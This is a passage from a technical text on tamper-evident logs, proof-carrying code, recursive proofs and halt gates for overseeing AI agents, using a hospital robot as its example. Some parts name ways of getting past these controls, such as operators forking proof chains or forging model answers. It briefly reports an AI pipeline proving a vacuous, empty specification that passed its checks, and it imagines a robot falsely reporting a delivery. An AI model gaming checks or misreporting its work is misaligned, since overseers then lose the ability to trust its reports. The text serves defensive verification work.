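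Mih defines a witness strictly. A server that the operator runs is only a replica. An outside service that dates each checkpoint without comparing it with the previous one confirms when the checkpoint existed, but not that the log continues from the earlier checkpoint. If the comparison fails, the witness must treat the failure as evidence of tampering rather than simply try again. Witnesses should also keep every checkpoint they accept, so that someone who steals the operator's signing key can't replace past checkpoints, though they could still forge future ones.

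A witness receives checkpoints but never sees the entries, so a hospital can keep its patients' data private and reveal only the size of the log and how often it signs. This also means that the witness can't vouch for the content of any entry. If the robot's speed sensor reads low, the hospital will have what Mih calls "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". The log will also be missing any events that nobody recorded.

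### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have relied on public Merkle logs for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority. If an authority issues a site's certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site, and the site's owner used to have little chance of noticing. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) was the first published specification of a remedy. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a receipt, a signed promise to include the certificate. Browsers refuse certificates with too few receipts. Site owners, or monitoring services on their behalf, search the logs for certificates the owners did not request.

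Coverage has kept growing. According to DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs*, Chrome now requires certification authorities to log every certificate, so DigiCert, an authority that also runs logs, has not let customers opt out since 1 June 2026. The logs have exposed several untrustworthy authorities, which then lost their trusted status, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

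The logs have also had problems. *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message on the Sigsum logging project's mailing list, mentions past split views, certificates that logs included too late, and a possible theft of a log's key. A receipt is only a promise to include a certificate, and the log may fail to do so. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, describes newer logs whose users check an inclusion proof instead. The Go programming language's standard tool for downloading packages checks such a proof for every package, using a log that Google runs.

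### The wrong bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. Cert Spotter had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which differed from the root that Yeti 2022 had signed for a log of that size.

Andrew Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. The log returned a valid certificate at that position, but the certificate's hash wasn't in the tree. Ayer then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found one of the altered versions in the tree. Its first byte was 182 instead of 183. DigiCert reported that the bit had changed before the log signed its root. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray can cause such an error.

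DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have had to either find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or sign a corrected root for the same 65,569,149 entries. But the log had already signed a different root for those entries, and monitors would have treated the two roots as evidence of tampering. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, was easier to fix. Its tree was sound but it was returning the wrong entries, so its operator only had to return the right ones.

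DigiCert made Yeti 2022 read-only, so it accepted no more certificates. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July and found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Websites with receipts inside their certificates didn't have to do anything. At the time, Chrome and Apple required between two and five receipts, depending on how long a certificate was valid, and at least one had to come from a log still in good standing. Older receipts from a retired log still counted towards the total. According to agwa.name, seven logs had already failed without affecting web users.

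*Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) attributes the later loss of other Yeti logs to database failures, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reports unrecoverable errors in another. The web can tolerate these failures because no certificate depends on a single log.

A hospital with one log per robot would have no spare log. A Merkle tree check fails in the same way whether a cosmic ray or a forger changed the data, so one faulty memory chip could make an honest log look forged. The hospital can reduce this risk by reading each entry back from storage and hashing it again before signing a checkpoint, which would probably have caught the Yeti error. It can also write to two logs on separate machines. It should decide in advance how to close a damaged log and open a new one whose first entry is the old log's last good checkpoint.

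### Three logs for AI agents

In 2026, several researchers applied these methods to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out with other software. Three of the researchers published measurements.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a small program that Zhang calls a kernel, for people who run agents on their own computers. Agents submit each action to the kernel, which checks the agent's permissions and budget and adds the action to a Merkle log. The trusted base includes the kernel but not the agent. On a desktop PC, the median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, mostly for writing to disk, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang altered a stored entry without going through the kernel, the inclusion proof for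 that entry failed.

That test didn't change the tree. Zhang states that someone with full control of the computer could stop the kernel, change the stored data and rebuild the tree, and PunkGo has no defence against this. It can export signed roots, but nothing yet sends them to an outside party. The kernel also records the agent's claims about what it did without checking them. It doesn't log the actions it refuses, so an investigator couldn't use the log to find out how often the robot's planner had asked for a forbidden speed.

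The prototype has a more immediate problem with long logs because it reloads all the earlier hashes for each new entry. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical, and a robot that logs once a second would reach that number in about 28 hours. Zhang expects that loading only the hashes it needs would fix this.

Agent Flight Recorder chains every entry, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and chains the roots of the batches so that nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed. It then publishes each batch's chained root on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared it with plain logging, mostly on simulated agents. The median time per entry rose from about 20 to 48 microseconds. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close the batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Storage per entry rose from 272 to 512 bytes, which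 comes to 16 gigabytes a year for a log with one entry per second.

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a different machine from the agent. The aiAuthZ gateway allows or refuses each action an agent requests and adds every decision, including refusals, to a hash chain. This took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. PunkGo's times include a durable write to disk, and the three prototypes ran on different hardware, so the figures can't be used to rank them. An agent that breaks out of its own machine still can't reach the log, but an administrator of the gateway could rewrite all of it. Readers could detect this only if a copy of the latest hash was kept outside the gateway.

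Kodathala's design also deals with erasure. Data protection law can oblige an organisation to delete someone's personal data, but deleting an entry would break a chain. aiAuthZ therefore includes only a hash of the content in the chain and stores the encrypted content beside it. To erase an entry, the gateway deletes the encrypted content, keeps the hash, and adds a new entry that records the erasure. The chain still verifies, and a later reader can see what the gateway decided but can't recover the content.

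However, a hash can reveal a short text. Someone who suspects that an entry read "insulin to ward 6, bed 12" can hash that phrase and see whether it matches. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses in a public log, and replaced the plain hash with a keyed function. Nobody can test a guess without querying the server, which stops answering queries about the address of anyone who has asked for deletion. A hospital could more simply add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store the number with the encrypted content, and delete the two together.

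### Choosing an outside anchor

An anchor is a place outside the operator's control where checkpoints are stored. It means a reader doesn't have to trust the operator, but the reader does have to trust something else, which becomes part of the trusted base.

| Anchor | What it adds to the trusted base | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation | Its honesty and its record-keeping | It colludes with the operator, or loses the checkpoints |
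| Public log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | It shows a split view, or closes |
| Blockchain | The network's survival, the finality of its records, and the link between an account and the robot | Fees rise, or the network stalls |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only anchor that the two sides of a dispute don't have to agree on in advance, because any other requires both to have already accepted a particular organisation, log or key. That's true of the place where the checkpoint is stored, but in this design readers still rely on the operator to tell them which blockchain account belongs to the robot. The tests also didn't include any of the other anchors, so the comparison is supported only by argument.

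The price depends almost entirely on the network. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. A robot that logs once a second would cost about $2.2 million a year on Ethereum and $720 on the cheaper network. Batches of 1,000 would cut both costs to a tenth, but would give the operator up to 17 minutes, instead of less than two, to alter an entry before it is fixed.

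Brömme cautions that when several agents send checkpoints at once, their order on a blockchain can depend on fees and network delays. The log therefore needs its own sequence numbers, and the blockchain's date shows only that a checkpoint existed by then.

The hospital knows in advance that the insurer, the regulator and the manufacturer might challenge its log, so it makes sense to send every checkpoint to all three. Their interests differ, and any one of them with an honest copy of a checkpoint can expose a later rewrite. A blockchain would add little, and Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Whichever anchor the hospital chooses will hold only hashes, so the hospital also needs a second copy of the entries somewhere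 the robot's operator can't delete them.

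## Attaching a proof to each step

The hospital's log records that the robot broke the speed limit at 02:16, but a log can't prevent a breach. A proof can rule one out in advance, or show afterwards that a computer carried out a step as prescribed. With proof-carrying code, a program's supplier proves that the program obeys a rule. Containment verification puts verified software around an unverified AI model. A recursive proof shows that a whole sequence of computations ran correctly. Updates complicate all three, so we assume for now that the robot's software stays the same.

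### Code that arrives with its proof

Suppose a contractor writes and signs the hospital robot's speed filter. Even honest contractors make mistakes, so the signature doesn't guarantee that the filter is correct. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a procedure that doesn't require the receiver of a program to trust its supplier.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lays down what the program may do, what it can assume when it starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
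2. The supplier compiles the program and computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the machine code and the policy. If this formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the machine code with the proof.
4. The receiver computes the verification condition again from the machine code that arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof really proves it.
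5. If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the program any number of times without checking it again.

The receiver has to repeat the computation in step 4 because a dishonest supplier could otherwise send a dangerous program with a valid but irrelevant proof, such as a proof that 1 = 1. The procedure needs no cryptography because if someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy.

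In a simple version of the filter, $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, in millimetres, and $v$ is the speed that the planner requests, in millimetres per second. Both are signed whole numbers.

```
1  if d > 2000, go to 4
2  if v < 1000, go to 4
3  v := 900
4  return v
```

The policy allows any values at the start and requires $d \le 2000 \Rightarrow v < 1000$ at the end. We get the verification condition by working backwards from the last line. Let $C_i$ be what must be true just before line $i$ for the program to finish correctly.

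$$
\begin{aligned}
C_4 &= (d \le 2000 \Rightarrow v < 1000)\\
C_3 &= (d \le 2000 \Rightarrow 900 < 1000)\\
C_2 &= (v < 1000 \Rightarrow C_4) \wedge (v \ge 1000 \Rightarrow C_3)\\
C_1 &= (d > 2000 \Rightarrow C_4) \wedge (d \le 2000 \Rightarrow C_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

$C_3$ is $C_4$ with 900 in place of $v$, because line 3 sets $v$ to 900. Each "if" contributes one condition for each branch. The verification condition is that $C_1$ holds for every $d$ and $v$, and the proof has three cases. If $d > 2000$, the policy requires nothing. If $d \le 2000$ and $v < 1000$, the speed is already low enough. Otherwise, the filter returns 900, which is less than 1000.

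Now suppose the tool that rewrote the filter changed line 3 to set $v$ to 1000. The limit is "below 1 metre per second", so this is wrong by one millimetre per second. $C_3$ now requires 1000 < 1000 whenever someone is within 2 metres. The verification condition is false, so the supplier can't prove it. Sending the old proof wouldn't help, because the receiver computes the condition from the new code.

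The same check defeats Thompson's attack on the filter. If a corrupted compiler leaves the test for people within 2 metres out of the machine code, no valid proof exists for that code. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced the filter, although it still has to trust the one that produced the checker. The proof also covers the same bytes that the robot's security chip measures, so one hash can identify the code in both the proof and the measurement.

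Loops make the proof harder because the supplier must add an invariant for each one. Suppose the sensor supplies 16 distances and the filter goes through them one at a time, keeping the smallest so far in $m$. The invariant could be "after $i$ readings, $m$ is no greater than any of the first $i$". The verification condition requires that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that after 16 readings it implies the conditions the rest of the filter relies on. Necula considers finding strong enough invariants the main difficulty in the general case. A supplier can sometimes make the proof easier by adding a check to the program, such as a test that $i$ does not exceed 16.

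Necula and Lee had already tried the method on packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Packet filters are small programs that run inside an operating system and select which network traffic an application receives. Each filter's proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further safety checks. According to Necula, these filters were ten times faster than equivalent filters for the Berkeley system, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

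Necula doubted that direct proofs of this kind would scale to programs of realistic size, and expected compilers to produce the proofs instead. AI has since made direct proofs practical for much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, written for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs rule out memory errors for any input up to 64 megabytes. Almost every program should be free of memory errors, and the researchers could generate the specifications automatically from existing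 tests. No existing test contains the hospital's speed limit, so someone has to write that specification.

### Shrinking the trusted base

A simple version of the checker in Necula's system takes only a couple of pages of code, but the program that generates the verification condition is much larger. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) reports that one such generator has 23,000 lines of C, and that a bug in it leads the supplier to prove, and the receiver to check, the wrong formula. Because both run the same generator, comparing their results won't expose the bug.

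In Appel's design, the receiver replaces the generator with a definition in logic of what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. In this definition, an instruction that would break the policy has no next state, even though the real processor would execute it. A program is safe if it can never reach a state without a next state, and the supplier has to prove this from the definitions and a few axioms. The definitions for a large part of the Sparc instruction set came to about 1,600 lines. If the receiver leaves an instruction out, the only consequence is that suppliers can't use it.

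*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, including the logic and the safety rule. A careful person could read that in a few days. The supplier has more work, because the proof now has to establish everything the generator used to assume.

### A proved boundary around an unproved model

The filter's verification condition has to hold for every $v$, which includes any speed the planner could request, so retraining the planner doesn't affect the proof. Moon and Varshney get the same result for AI agents with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI model as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to hold for any action of the declared type that the procedure could return.

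They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework that repeatedly prompts a model for an action and carries it out. In the version they verified, the model can choose from four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

The proof has two levels. An abstract model describes safe behaviour, and a more detailed one describes how the framework handles each action. At the abstract level, Dafny checked an initial-state lemma and an inductive-step lemma:

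$$
\text{Init}(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(s), \qquad
\text{Safe}(s) \wedge \text{Next}(s, a, s') \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(s') \text{ for every action } a.
$$

Two more lemmas connect the levels. They show that both models start in matching states and that every step of the detailed model, for any action, has a matching step in the abstract one. By induction, no sequence of actions can make the detailed model produce an effect that the policy forbids. The proof also covers refused actions because it treats each one as a step with no effect.

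An AI pipeline wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agent's program. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. Besides the policy, the tool and the interface, the trusted base includes the definitions that match the two levels and the code that turns the model's raw text into an action. The proof doesn't cover timing, simultaneous operations or hardware faults. When Moon and Varshney ran the Python version on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones. This test is useful evidence that the translation is correct, but it doesn't prove it.

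The guarantee is weaker when the interface allows broader actions. If one of the actions is "run this command on the computer", the system can do almost anything with that single permitted action.

Another approach is to check each action just before it runs. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express proposed actions as logical constraints, and an automatic solver determines whether they would break a rule. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. No attack succeeded in their tests, including a simulated theft of company data that the agent abandoned after 12 rounds. They prefer this to proof-carrying code because a proof written by a model may not match what the agent then does. That's a good reason not to let an agent prove things about its own description of an action, but it doesn't apply to Necula's procedure, where the receiver computes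 the condition from the code it will run. Wu and colleagues' system also depends on its constraints matching the real action.

Some harms are hard to express as rules at a boundary. A limit on single payments doesn't stop an agent from splitting a large transfer into small ones, unless the policy also keeps a running total. The speed filter doesn't stop a robot from parking across a fire exit. A policy with a map could forbid that, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

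The proofs cannot cover other harms, because those harms depend on meaning. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method. The robot may follow the rules in every motor command and yet tell a nurse that it has delivered insulin that is still in its drawer.

### Proofs that contain earlier proofs

A proof about the filter's code shows how the filter would behave, but it doesn't show an investigator that the robot computed a particular past result correctly. A cryptographic proof of execution can do that for one step, by showing that the program turned some starting state into some final state. If the proofs are separate, though, the operator could leave out a step, repeat one or change the order, and each proof would still be valid.

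A recursive proof closes the gap by including a check of the proof before it. Let $s_0$ be the agreed starting state, $F$ the program that performs one step, and $V$ the program that verifies proofs. The proof $\pi_k$ shows that its maker knew a state $s_{k-1}$ and a proof $\pi_{k-1}$ for which

$$V(k-1,\, s_{k-1},\, \pi_{k-1}) = \text{accept} \quad\text{and}\quad s_k = F(s_{k-1}).$$

At the first step there is no earlier proof, so the state before it must simply be $s_0$. If a step uses sensor readings, $F$ takes them as a further input. A reader who checks $\pi_k$ learns by induction that all $k$ steps ran correctly and in order. ($F$ is the same at every step, and a chain that lets it change needs extra rules.)

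The idea dates from Valiant's 2008 paper *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, which describes a computation so long that many generations of people have to run it. Each generation hands the next the current state of the computation and a proof that the state is correct, because its successors might otherwise abandon the project. A complete record of a computation of $t$ steps with $k$ units of memory would take $tk$ units of storage, and every generation would have to read all of it. The short proofs that existed at the time saved the reader work, but making them still required memory for the whole history. Valiant's solution was to merge two proofs into one of the same length, which in effect shows that whoever merged them had seen convincing proofs of both claims.

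The words "I have seen" are essential because many acceptable short cryptographic proofs of false statements exist. Security comes from the fact that nobody can feasibly find one, so proving that an acceptable proof exists does not show that the statement is true. Valiant needed proofs of knowledge, which show that the maker had the earlier proof. Formally, a procedure called the extractor must be able to recover the earlier proof by interacting with the maker. Valiant could not prove that suitable proofs exist without an idealised random function, and assumed that they do. Afshar and Goyal, in *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, use more standard assumptions and allow the input to arrive bit by bit, as a robot's sensor readings do.

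Verifying a whole proof inside every step is expensive, and later designs called folding schemes postpone most of the work. Suppose the maker of the proof has to show that $A w_1 = b_1$ for one step and $A w_2 = b_2$ for the next. The verifier picks a random number $r$, and the maker combines the two equations into one:

$$A(w_1 + r w_2) = b_1 + r b_2.$$

If either original equation is false, the combined one is true for at most one of about $2^{256}$ possible values of $r$, so a false equation almost certainly makes the combined one false. The maker folds each new step into a running equation this way and needs a full proof only for the final equation. Real computations also involve multiplication, which adds a correction term. In practice $r$ comes from a hash, so folding is vulnerable to the kind of bug that OtterSec found in six proof systems, where the hash's input was incomplete.

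### Can an operator get past a failed step?

*Binding Agent ID* presents BAID, a system that makes recursive proofs for AI agents. In each turn of a conversation, the agent sends a prompt to a model on a remote server, receives an answer, may use a tool, and updates its state. Each turn's proof covers the previous proof, the origin of the answer, and the agent's own processing.

The paper argues that nobody can skip a failed step, because the next proof would have to include a successful check of an invalid one. If the proof system is sound, this argument holds against extending a broken chain, but it leaves other ways to cheat.

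A recursive proof shows that correct steps lead to a state, but not that the operator followed only one path. If step 500 fails, the operator still has the valid proof for step 499 and can compute a different step 500 with more convenient inputs. The operator could also continue from two versions of step 500, if both are valid, and show the results to different readers. The remedy is the same as for a log with a split view. If the insurer holds a checkpoint for step 500, the operator can't later substitute another.

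The machine that runs the agent can also forge the model's answer. BAID's threat model includes an attacker who controls that machine, and BAID relies on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, to defend against it. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity with a signature. After that, both ends protect the data with shared secret keys. In BAID's description, the agent's machine runs the connection alone and supplies those keys to the proof. Anyone who holds the keys can encrypt a false answer and attach a valid authentication tag. The proof would then attribute to the server an answer it never sent. Some other systems prevent this by giving a third party a share of the keys or by sending the connection through it.

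Proof that an answer is genuine establishes only which server sent it, not which model the server ran or whether it ran the model correctly.

The length of the chain raises a more theoretical problem. In Valiant's definition, the extractor may take $m$ times as long as the maker of the proof, so extracting from $n$ nested proofs may take $m^n$ times as long. Merging proofs in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, gives 20 levels for a million steps. BAID nests each proof in the next, which gives a million levels, and even with $m = 2$ the bound is useless. Designers usually assume that long chains are secure anyway, and they may well be right, but BAID's induction doesn't prove it.

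Finally, a missing proof doesn't stop a motor. The robot halts only if some other mechanism refuses to act without the proof.

### What recursive proofs cost

*Binding Agent ID* measured five steps on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. The prototype used RISC Zero, which makes proofs about the execution of ordinary programs.

| Step | Running it | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
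|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the owner's face | 9 ms | 15 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the configuration | 13 ms | 31 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 38 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Proving a step took between 1,700 and 2,600 times as long as running it. If the cost rose by the same ratio, a computation that costs $1 to run would cost about $2,000 to prove.

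The paper's appendix gives the proof size as 150 to 250 kilobytes regardless of the number of steps, but in the measurements the proof grew by about 250 kilobytes at every step. At that rate, the proof for a chain of 1,000 steps would be 250 megabytes and take about 20 seconds to check. The growth is probably because the prototype used RISC Zero's "composite" format, which carries earlier proofs along with the new one. Compressing them into one short proof would keep the size constant, but it would take extra time that the measurements don't include.

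All five steps together ran in 73 milliseconds, while checking the last proof took 93, so a reader with all the inputs could have re-run the whole sequence faster than checking the proof. Checking a proof saves time only when the computation is long. For programs this short, the proof's advantage is privacy, because the reader doesn't need the owner's face data, the configuration or the connection keys.

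None of these times includes running a neural network, because BAID's model runs on the remote server and the proof covers only where its answer came from. If the robot's planner takes 50 milliseconds per decision, proving one decision would take between 80 and 130 seconds at BAID's ratios. This estimate is rough, since proof systems designed for neural networks can be much more efficient than a general one, and faster hardware would help. But for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, proving would have to be about a thousand times faster to match the rate of decisions.

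Attestation takes far less computation, because the program runs at close to its normal speed and the reader only checks a short signed report. But the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to forge that report.

| Method | Extra work for the operator | Work for the reader | What the reader relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Keep every input | Repeat the computation | Complete inputs and exactly repeatable results |
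| Attestation | Little | Check a signature and a measurement | The chip, its maker and its physical protection |
| Recursive proof | About 2,000 times the computation in BAID's tests | Check the latest proof | The proof system and the program it describes |

A neural network's output can be difficult to reproduce exactly, because different processors may round numbers differently. The speed filter is easy to re-run exactly, since it uses only whole numbers and takes a tiny fraction of a second. The hospital's best option is probably to prove the filter correct once before installing it, use attestation to check that the robot is running it, and keep the inputs so that an investigator can re-run it. A recursive proof would be worthwhile mainly if the hospital had to convince someone who isn't allowed to see the inputs.

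### Correct proofs of the wrong rule

The proof of the four-line filter is valid, but the filter is dangerous. The policy requires $v$ to be less than 1000, so if the planner requests −3000, the filter lets it through and the robot reverses at 3 metres per second with someone right behind it. The policy should have limited $v$ in both directions. A recursive proof would confirm that the filter had correctly returned −3000, and an attestation would confirm that the approved filter was running.

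A specification can also be true because it requires nothing. Moon and Varshney found this with an agent that should open only approved documents. Their AI pipeline started from a template with a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the AI was given the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. Dafny then proved that every call on the empty list was approved. This specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality tests, including one meant to detect empty specifications. Without the code, the AI used the list of tool calls to represent documents and proved a meaningful rule.

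Moon and Varshney propose also testing that each rule applies in at least one state the system can reach. The hospital could do this by finding a case where a person is within 2 metres, the planner requests 1.5 metres per second, and the filter has to intervene. It could also write deliberately bad filters, including one that always returns −3000, and check whether the specification rejects them, though such tests catch only the mistakes that someone thinks to try.

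Even with the sign corrected, the robot's movement may not match the number the filter returns. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. A person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds that may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The distance between them can shrink by 0.3 metres between two readings. It then shrinks by another 1.4 metres in the half second the robot needs to slow to 1 metre per second. For the robot itself to stay within the limit, the filter would have to start slowing it when the reading is about 3.8 metres instead of 2.

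With the threshold at 2 metres, the robot is still moving at 1.3 metres per second 0.2 seconds after it starts braking, and the person is 1.4 metres away. Entry 2 of the hospital's log has the same figures, so a filter with a valid proof could have caused that breach.

A better threshold still depends on the sensor, and every proof stays valid even when a reading is false. A signature on a reading shows which sensor produced it, but not whether it is accurate. A second sensor of a different type would expose many faults, such as tape over one lens, though a linen trolley could hide a child from both sensors.

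## Stopping when a step cannot be verified

Under the halt rule, a step without acceptable evidence does not run. Suppose version 4 of the hospital robot's filter arrives with a proof that the checker can't read. The filter may be good. If the hospital waits, it loses some time but can still install version 4 when a readable proof arrives. If it installs version 4 first and checks it afterwards, the robot may already have a bad update routine, which can approve any later update.

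The induction treats every unverified step alike, but the damage depends on what the step could have changed. A robot's sensors can measure its position again after an unchecked drive down a corridor, whereas an unchecked update could have changed the filter, the stored keys and any log entries that nobody else holds.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Zhou measures how much of a chain survives an unverified link. In a chain of AI agents $v_0 \to v_1 \to \dots \to v_n$, the first member is a person or an organisation, and each agent passes its output to the next. Zhou counts an agent as unverifiable if it makes no commitment to reproducible output, so that nobody can re-run its model and compare the results. The chain verifiability depth is the position of the first such agent,

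$$\text{CVD}(v_n) = \min\{\, j \ge 1 : v_j \text{ is unverifiable} \,\},$$

or $n$ if there is none. In these terms, Zhou's theorem is that if the depth is $k < n$, nobody can trace the output of any agent after $v_k$ back to $v_0$.

The proof begins with the agent $v_k$, which may have run any model and signed the result. Re-running $v_{k+1}$ shows that it processed its input faithfully, but that input came from $v_k$, and every later agent has the same problem. A missing log record causes the same problem, because nobody can re-run an agent without its recorded input.

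The argument is sound, but the depth measure can mislead. If only the last of five agents is unverifiable, the depth is 5, the same as for a fully verified chain. Counting the verified agents before the first gap would be clearer, since it gives 4 for the first chain and 5 for the second. The definition also accepts agents that people can verify only statistically. If each of five agents deviates 4.5% of the time, which 100 clean tests can't rule out, the chain could contain a deviation in up to 22.5% of its runs and still have full depth.

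The theorem also concerns where an output came from, not whether it is right. If the unverifiable agent writes a speed filter and a proof, the proof checker can test them without knowing who wrote them, which is why Necula's procedure accepts code from anyone. A chain can continue past an unverifiable step wherever someone can check the result directly. Checking is easy for a route on a map but much harder for a medical diagnosis.

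When Zhou's design finds a gap, it records the gap in the log, lowers the trust level of the agents that follow, and continues. This suits agents that draft reports better than agents that control motors, because a person can discard a report but can't take back a motor command.

### Restarting after a gap

Suppose the hospital discovers that a technician installed version 2 without a check, and the robot now runs version 3. The hospital could erase the robot's storage, load version 3 from a copy with a known hash, check the filter's proof and the update routine, create new keys, and get a fresh attestation from the security chip. If every check succeeds, the hospital has established $P$ for this state without relying on the old chain, and the induction can restart from there.

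The restart works only if nothing unchecked survives it. Erasing the main storage leaves the small programs inside the motor controllers in place. Version 3's planner also learned from version 2's journey records, which could be false. The filter's proof holds for any planner, so false records wouldn't undermine the speed limit, but they could affect everything else the planner does.

Because the history is lost, no later check can establish what version 2 did while it was running, including whether it leaked a patient's records. The new log should begin with an entry that gives the dates of the gap and the last good checkpoint before it, so that investigators know which entries to distrust.

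### Should hardware refuse code without a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the halt rule into all powerful hardware. A graphics processor that trains AI, a drone or a DNA synthesis machine would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

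Their case rests on an adversary more capable than the system's testers, since a hostile AI may find a fault that the testers missed. They argue that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well discover how.

This is correct for a completely described machine with finitely many states, because someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and if all of them are safe, the list is a proof. But hardware can only test whether the supplier has found a proof, not whether one exists. A program with 1 kilobyte of memory can have about $10^{2466}$ states, so the list may be impossible to write down, and a shorter proof may not exist or may be hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. The argument is even weaker for a physical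 machine. If the description leaves out the grip of the floor, it may be impossible to prove from it that the robot stops in time, even if the robot always does.

The rule therefore blocks every safe action for which nobody can find a proof. Some of these refusals are unavoidable. Zhou cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its output is safe. A gate that always gives an answer and never admits an unsafe program must therefore refuse some safe ones.

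How much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. An idle graphics processor costs money, and Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival might be worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion. But if an infusion pump has a known security hole, and the maker has a repair but no proof, refusing the repair keeps the hole open. The halt rule always leaves the old version in place, so it is safe only if the old version is still safe.

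Suppliers can reduce the loss by designing programs that are easy to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. They may be right for rules about honesty or harm, but for rules as simple as a speed limit, a proved filter like the robot's is enough.

### A gate in five steps

A gate is the mechanism that applies the halt rule to each step. Two papers describe gates for AI agents in detail. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) requires signed statements from independent sources before an agent can do something irreversible, such as prescribe a drug. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) has several independent evaluators vote on a structured record of the proposed action, which it calls a "Justification Proof". This record is a file of facts, policies and limits, not a mathematical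 proof.

Suppose the robot wants to open its medicine drawer on ward 6.

1. **Check before the action takes effect.** The robot has no power to open the drawer itself. It declares what it wants to do, and the gate replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it needs. The pharmacy's computer must confirm the order, and a badge reader must confirm that a nurse is present. Each signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time. The gate checks the signatures, the identifier, the expiry times and that nothing is missing, and only then applies its policy.
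2. **Treat a missing answer as a failure.** If the badge reader is offline, the drawer stays shut. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate refuses by default. He and Yu's gate rejects the action or passes it to a person when it has too few votes, and nothing runs while that person decides.
3. **Enter the safe state.** The robot keeps the drawer locked and its brakes on, and tells the ward that the delivery has failed.
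4. **Record the stop.** The log entry states which evidence was missing or wrong. He and Yu record refusals as well as approvals, which PunkGo doesn't do.
5. **Resume only on fresh evidence.** The robot makes a new request with a new identifier. It can't reuse the old statements, because each signature covers the old identifier.

The order of the fourth step matters for irreversible actions. He and Yu's published procedure writes the complete record after the action, so if the log fails at that moment, the action could be left without a complete record. Their prototype avoids most of this problem by writing entries in stages, recording the proposal, votes and permission before the outcome.

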